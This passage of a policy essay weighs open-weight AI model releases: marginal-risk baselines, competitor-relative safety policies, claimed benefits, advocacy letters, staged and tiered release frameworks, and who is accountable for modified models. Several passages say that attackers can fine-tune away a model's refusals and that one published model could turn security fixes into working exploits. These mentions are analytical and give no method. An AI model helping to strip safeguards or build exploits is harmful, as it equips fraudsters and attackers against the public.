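A week later the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which President Biden had requested in an executive order. NTIA recommended against restricting the weights of models that were then available. It advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence of emerging risks from open-weight models and keep open the option of limiting access later.

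NTIA acknowledged that its report offered relatively little insight into future releases. The models have since changed a good deal. One organisation that responded to NTIA's consultation estimated that open models were about a year and a half behind closed ones, while the 2026 estimates are all under a year. NTIA's conclusion about the systems of July 2024 is therefore of little use in judging a model released today, which it was not meant to cover.

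President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. A June 2026 order called for a voluntary process for evaluating certain frontier models, in which developers might give the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners. According to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026), that part of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing. The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report no longer described marginal risk as a matter of consensus.

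### How the baseline can hide growing risk

Developers use different baselines for "risk without the release". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models, all of which are in use. Two companies can therefore both report a small marginal risk and mean different things.

Alaga and Chen (2025) address this problem in *Marginal Risk Relative to What? Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, the workshop paper that the February 2026 Report cites for its warning about accumulating risk. They compare two baselines. A "pre-AI" baseline excludes modern AI systems and might, for example, include only the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers' safety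 policies were inconsistent about which baseline they used.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose that each new release adds 5% to the risk left by the one before. If R₀ is the original risk, the risk after n releases is

Rₙ = R₀ × 1.05ⁿ

Suppose also that a regulator forbids any release that raises risk by more than 10%.

| Release | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the original baseline |
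|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 5% |
| Second | 5% | 10.25% |
| Fifth | 5% | 27.6% |
| Tenth | 5% | 62.9% |

If the regulator compares each release with the one before it, all ten pass, and the risk ends up 63% higher. If it compares each release with the original baseline, the second one fails.

Percentages also don't show the size of the harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. If the original risk in the example were 1,000 victims a year, the first release would add 50 victims and the tenth about 78, though both add 5%. A limit on the number of victims each release may add would eventually stop this series, but not one in which every release added 50.

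The example shows that a regulator who looks only at the risk added by the latest release can miss a large increase in the total. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against approving an open-weight release by comparing it with the developer's previous one. Real releases will not follow such a regular pattern. Some may add no risk, and better defences can reduce the total.

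A fixed baseline is workable for at least some risks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to use historical rates, past incidents and expert advice to estimate each stage of a harmful scenario without language models. The analyst then estimates how much the models change each stage. Estimating the baseline should become harder over time, as fewer incidents happen without any use of AI.

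#### Company policies that refer to competitors

Several developers' safety policies judge risk against a baseline that can change with competitors' models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the policies of 13 organisations in October 2025 and found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk of their models compared with competitors'. OpenAI, for instance, said it might lower its requirements if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the other developer.

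Open-weight releases can affect the safeguards on closed models. Microsoft's policy mentioned "currently available open-weights models" as a point of comparison. Under Google DeepMind's policy, the company might adjust its security if a model was not meaningfully more capable than publicly available ones with weaker security. If a company lowered its standards for this reason, the open-weight release would add more risk than an analyst would find by studying the open-weight model alone.

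Williams and colleagues point out how unusual this is. An airline would struggle to persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor's planes had killed more people.

### Whether others would have created the risk anyway

Developers can reasonably object that, under a fixed baseline, they get blamed for other people's decisions. In the example, the tenth release appears to raise risk by 62.9%, but risk was already 55.1% above the original level before it came out. To judge what one developer's decision changes, it is better to compare risk after the release with risk just before it. OpenAI used this reasoning when it compared gpt-oss with open-weight models that attackers could already download.

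The objection is weaker when the competing models are expected but not yet released. Suppose three developers are each about to release a model that would be equally useful to fraudsters, and any one of the models would be enough to create 100 more victims a year. If each developer assumes the other two will go ahead, each correctly calculates that its own release adds no victims. The three calculations add up to zero, even though the releases together create 100 more victims a year.

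*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that a company could behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to do the same. A developer that relies on this argument has to predict what its competitors will do, and it has a commercial reason to predict that they will be reckless.

If a competitor would have released a similar model six months later, the earlier release still adds risk during those six months. It also gives defenders six months less to prepare.

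Even an existing competitor does not make a second release harmless. Williams and colleagues describe ways in which total risk can rise:

- Some harms increase with the number of users. If a model gives bad health advice, more people will receive it when a second company lowers its standards too.
- An attacker might combine two models with different strengths and do more harm than either would allow alone.
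- A company may overestimate its competitor's model or overlook some of its safeguards.

The last problem should be smaller when the competitor's weights are public, because anyone can test them. It would still take some effort to find out what a skilled attacker could get from the model by fine-tuning it.

The weakness of a fixed baseline is that it favours whoever releases first. Under the 10% limit, the first developer in the example passes and the second fails, although both add almost the same risk. Earlier companies could use up the allowance and shut out a latecomer with a safer model.

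It makes sense to measure added risk against both the previous release and a fixed baseline. The first comparison helps establish what a developer is responsible for, and the second shows whether the total risk has become too high. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers say which baseline they are using and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. With open weights, that preparation has to begin early because nobody can lower the total by withdrawing the models. The reduction has to come from outside the models, for example from faster software updates or companies that check orders for dangerous DNA.

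### The benefits, from measured to argued

The evidence for the benefits of open weights is uneven. Some benefits follow directly from having the files, a few have been partly measured, and the case for others depends largely on economic reasoning or comparisons with open source software.

#### Safety research

The benefit to research is the easiest to demonstrate, because much of the evidence about safeguards depends on access to model weights. Deeb and Roger could not have shown that unlearning leaves knowledge in the weights without weights to retrain. Kapoor and colleagues add that closed developers regularly retire models, after which researchers cannot repeat experiments on them. Safety filters also hinder some studies. One team needed a model without them to simulate how people behave online, including how they insult each other.

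Some experiments require more than a model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues had to train their own models to test data filtering because they needed control over the training data. James Landay of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI similarly says in the institute's article on open source AI that outsiders need the training data to properly test or reproduce a developer's work.

These examples show that open weights make certain research possible, but not how much of that work researchers could do under supervised access, or how many of them need the most capable models. Many of the tampering experiments used models with 8 billion weights or fewer.

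#### Privacy and cost

A hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patient records to the developer. The advantage is smaller for organisations that run the model on a rented cloud service, because they have to trust the cloud company instead. None of this shows how many organisations choose open weights for this reason, or how well they protect their own machines.

The main saving is on training. According to Kapoor and colleagues, training Meta's Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours of GPU time, which would have cost about $6 million at February 2024 rental prices. Anyone who downloads the models avoids that cost but still has to pay for the computers that run them, and the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware. AISI's hacking tests compared running costs directly for one kind of task, and an attempt with the open-weight model cost little more than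 half as much as one with the closed model.

There is much less evidence about the economy as a whole. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found few studies of the economic effects of advanced open-weight models, so they relied on related fields. They cite an estimate that open source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. Open-weight models may have a similar effect, but the estimate can't be applied to them directly because they are expensive to run and harder for outsiders to improve.

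#### Outside scrutiny

People with the weights can check for biases, security flaws and differences between what a developer claims and what its model does. Kapoor and colleagues cite the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which developers of major open models tended to disclose more than developers of closed ones. The index measures disclosure, not safety, and companies that publish weights may already have been inclined to share information.

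Access doesn't guarantee that anyone will do the checks. Bateman and colleagues also point out that people cannot yet analyse a model as fully as ordinary software, whose code they can read.

#### Local adaptation and minority languages

Large companies have little commercial reason to serve a language with few speakers. When a model's weights are released, a university or small firm can fine-tune it for that language. Some projects have done this, including one from 2023 that Kapoor and colleagues cite, but there is little evidence about how much the speakers have benefited.

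Figures on activity are easier to find. According to Özcan and colleagues, GitHub counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on its platform in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before. Some of these projects may have no users, however. GitHub also reported a surge in contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America, but linked it only indirectly to open AI tools.

Publishing weights may not help people who lack the computers or training to use them. Bateman and colleagues give the example of an open-weight model with a permissive licence but poor documentation and limited ability outside English. A closed model from a non-profit that offered free support in poorer countries might do more for people there.

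#### Less dependence on a few firms

If thousands of products use the same closed model, its owner can raise prices, change its behaviour or withdraw it, and one flaw in the model can affect all those products. Open weights give customers an alternative and let people outside the largest companies decide what a model should and shouldn't do.

The case for this benefit rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. Kapoor and colleagues expect open weights to increase competition among companies that build products on AI models, but think open weights are unlikely to do much to reduce concentration among suppliers of computing power and specialised chips. Open-weight developers also don't usually see how people use their models, while closed developers can use that information to improve theirs.

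Open weights don't necessarily produce variety either. Concordia AI and Z.AI warn that if a few open models underlie most products, any flaws in those models will spread to the products. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026), the commentator Simon Hedlin writes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. A business that adopts one may come to depend on a Chinese provider instead of an American one, though less heavily, because the developer can't switch off a copy the business already has.

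Many of these benefits come from the same properties as the risks. The freedom to change a model lets a researcher study it, a small company teach it a new language and a criminal remove its refusals. A developer can't release weights that only the researcher and the company can modify, so much of the debate is about which models to release and when.

### The case for openness

Supporters of open weights have usually argued that openness contributes to safety. More than 1,800 researchers, technologists and policymakers signed a letter saying so in October 2023, according to Columbia IGP's *Openness as Antidote*. Columbia's researchers also argue that safety depends on the whole system around a model, including its filters and the organisation that runs it. That is a good argument about a company's product, but it doesn't address an attacker, who can run the model without any of those protections.

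The most prominent recent statement is the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. It compares open weights with the open source software that now supports most of the internet. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia and Microsoft led the effort. The letter had 32 signatories on the first day, and Microsoft later put the number at more than 270. The signatories include Meta, Google and OpenAI. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison describes the letter as an attempt to discourage the US government from banning or limiting open-weight models.

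The signatories do not deny the dangers. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) quotes them as acknowledging "real and distinct risks", including the developer's loss of control and the difficulty of tracing modified versions. They argue that prohibition is the wrong response for two main reasons:

- Attackers increasingly use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to find weaknesses and practise their response.
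- Closed models can fail too, and concentrating the most advanced AI in a few of them would create single points of failure.

The argument that open-weight models help defenders is strongest for software security. A company can use one to find flaws in its own code without sending the code to anyone, then fix them. However, attackers need only one flaw that the company missed, and many organisations are slow to install updates. The argument is much weaker for sexual deepfakes, because access to the same image generator gives the person depicted almost no protection.

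Many signatories would profit from the policy they recommend. Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models, and Microsoft rents out computers that run them. But OpenAI and Google earn money from closed models, so self-interest doesn't explain every signature. EconoTimes notes that the letter's claims about lower costs are arguments, not reports of actual savings.

### The case for a capability limit

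Others accept open release for most models but not for the most dangerous ones. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued for restricting highly capable models and pursuing the goals of openness in other ways. One option is structured access, in which a developer lets outsiders study a model under conditions it controls. For example, an auditor might examine the weights on the developer's computers.

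Structured access can support audits and much safety research, but it does little for a hospital that wants to keep its records on its own machines, or for a company that wants a model nobody can withdraw. It also leaves the developer to decide who counts as a legitimate researcher, unless someone else takes on that task.

The limit for an open-weight model would probably have to be lower than for a closed one. Concordia AI and Z.AI argue that developers should judge a closed model by what it can do with its safeguards in place, and an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could get it to do through fine-tuning. Two models with identical weights could then fall on different sides of the limit because only the closed one has a provider who can monitor users.

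Hedlin objects that if the United States banned open-weight models, Chinese ones would continue to spread, so Americans would lose the benefits while the risk remained. He proposes that the government commit tens of billions of dollars to pay developers who meet targets for both performance and safety. He also argues that the United States and China could agree on common rules more easily if both had frontier open-weight models subject to them.

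His first point is another version of the claim that others would create the risk anyway. It is persuasive when equally capable Chinese models are already available, but less so for an American model that would be clearly ahead of them, because that model might be the first to give attackers a dangerous ability. His proposal also depends on safeguards that survive retraining, and researchers have not yet built any that reliably do so in a useful model.

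### Release in stages or by tiers

A third group of proposals replaces the single choice between open and closed release with stages or tiers. In a staged release, a developer gives a model to progressively larger groups and publishes the weights last, if at all. In a tiered system, the rules become stricter as the assessed risk increases.

Özcan and colleagues propose tiers based on demonstrated safety, with open release only when credible evidence shows that the developer can manage the risks. They argue that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. The signatories of the July letter put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions and ask governments to avoid premature ones. This difference matters most when evidence is thin, as it is for most kinds of misuse.

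If regulators strictly applied the standard of demonstrated safety, developers of dangerous models could not meet it by improving refusals, because attackers can train those away. Developers would have to show that the model lacked the dangerous ability even after fine-tuning. In practice, the proposal might work much like a capability limit, though it would treat weaker models leniently.

The most detailed recent proposal is the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* of November 2026, by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models. The framework divides releases into three zones.

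| Zone | Condition | Recommended decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even for versions that others have maliciously modified | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of feedback |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with safeguards by the developer and the hosting platforms | Release in stages, give access to vetted researchers, or offer the model through an API while evaluation continues |
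| Red | The model crosses a defined limit, for example on biological threats | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again |

Concordia AI and Z.AI suggest placing a model by considering where people will use it, who might cause harm, what the model makes possible and how well society could withstand the damage. The same model could become acceptable later if defences improved. The organisations provide no formula for combining these judgements, so careful developers could reach different answers.

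Z.AI's GLM-5.3 has been cited as an example of staged release. Vetted security partners tested the model first, wider access followed, and the company published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. This gave the partners time to look for problems, but the published model could still turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks.

Another part of the framework has a moving baseline. Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend the most demanding tests and outside audits for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, standard tests for models that match them, and lighter measures for models well below them. Because the best closed models keep improving, a model that would have needed an outside audit in 2026 might qualify for lighter measures in 2028 even though it was no less dangerous. This is the problem Alaga and Chen describe. The fixed limits that define the red zone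 and the recommended periodic reviews of cumulative trends guard against it, provided that developers don't relax those limits too.

The framework is also voluntary. A developer can classify its own model, and one of the two organisations behind the proposal has a commercial interest in releasing models. The framework's value will depend on whether it leads companies to postpone profitable releases.

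### Deciding when nobody can undo the decision

A developer that keeps a model closed can still publish its weights later, but it cannot recall them once they are public. The developer therefore has a reason to wait whenever waiting is likely to reveal something useful. A calculation with invented numbers shows when that reason is strong enough to justify delaying release.

Suppose a model would bring 10 units of benefit every three months for two years, or 80 in total. There is a 10% chance that it has a dangerous ability, in which case releasing the weights would cause 500 units of harm. Three months of testing would be certain to reveal the ability if it exists.

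- If the developer releases the weights immediately, the expected result is 80 − (0.1 × 500) = 30.
- If it tests first and releases only a safe model, it loses three months of benefits, and the expected result is 0.9 × 70 = 63.
- If it could withdraw a dangerous model after three months, when the model had brought 10 units of benefit and caused 50 of harm, immediate release would give (0.9 × 80) + 0.1 × (10 − 50) = 68.

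With these numbers, releasing the model immediately would be slightly better than waiting if the developer could withdraw it later, and much worse if it couldn't.

The calculation does not always favour delay, though. If the chance of danger were 1%, releasing immediately would give 80 − 5 = 75, while testing first would give 0.99 × 70 = 69.3. Even at the original 10%, a developer that waited three months for uninformative tests and then published the weights anyway would get 70 − 50 = 20, less than if it had released them at the start.

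Real developers don't know these numbers, and they don't bear most of the harm. The calculation also treats a benefit to one person as cancelling a harm to another, which many people would reject when the harm is severe. It still supports the conclusions that precautions are most valuable for models with a substantial chance of being dangerous, and that a delay is worthwhile only if someone uses the time to test the model or strengthen defences.

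### Who is accountable for a modified model

Suppose one company publishes a model, a stranger removes its refusals, a website hosts the modified version and a fraudster uses it. All four contributed to the harm, and the person who removed the refusals may be anonymous. Licences offer limited help. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

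Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, separates the companies that provide a model from those that adapt and host it. This is a useful way to divide responsibility, because each can prevent different things:

- The original developer can filter the training data, test the model with its safeguards removed and decide whether to publish it.
- A company that fine-tunes the model can test it again, since even harmless training data may weaken refusals.
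- A hosting platform can remove versions made for abuse and act against accounts that repeatedly upload them.
- A business that offers the model to customers can add filters and monitor how people use it.

Regulation so far focuses mainly on the period before release. The European Union's AI Act partly exempts open models from its obligations. Özcan and colleagues explain that, because open models are hard to monitor after release, the voluntary code accompanying the Act encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on their models.

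Researchers have repeatedly documented the removal of refusals since 2023, so developers can no longer plausibly call it unforeseeable. It is reasonable to expect them to test for it and to hold them responsible if they ignore the results when releasing a model. But making them liable for every later misuse could discourage the release of even weak models, whose benefits are most likely to exceed their risks, and would give platforms and people who adapt models less reason to be careful.
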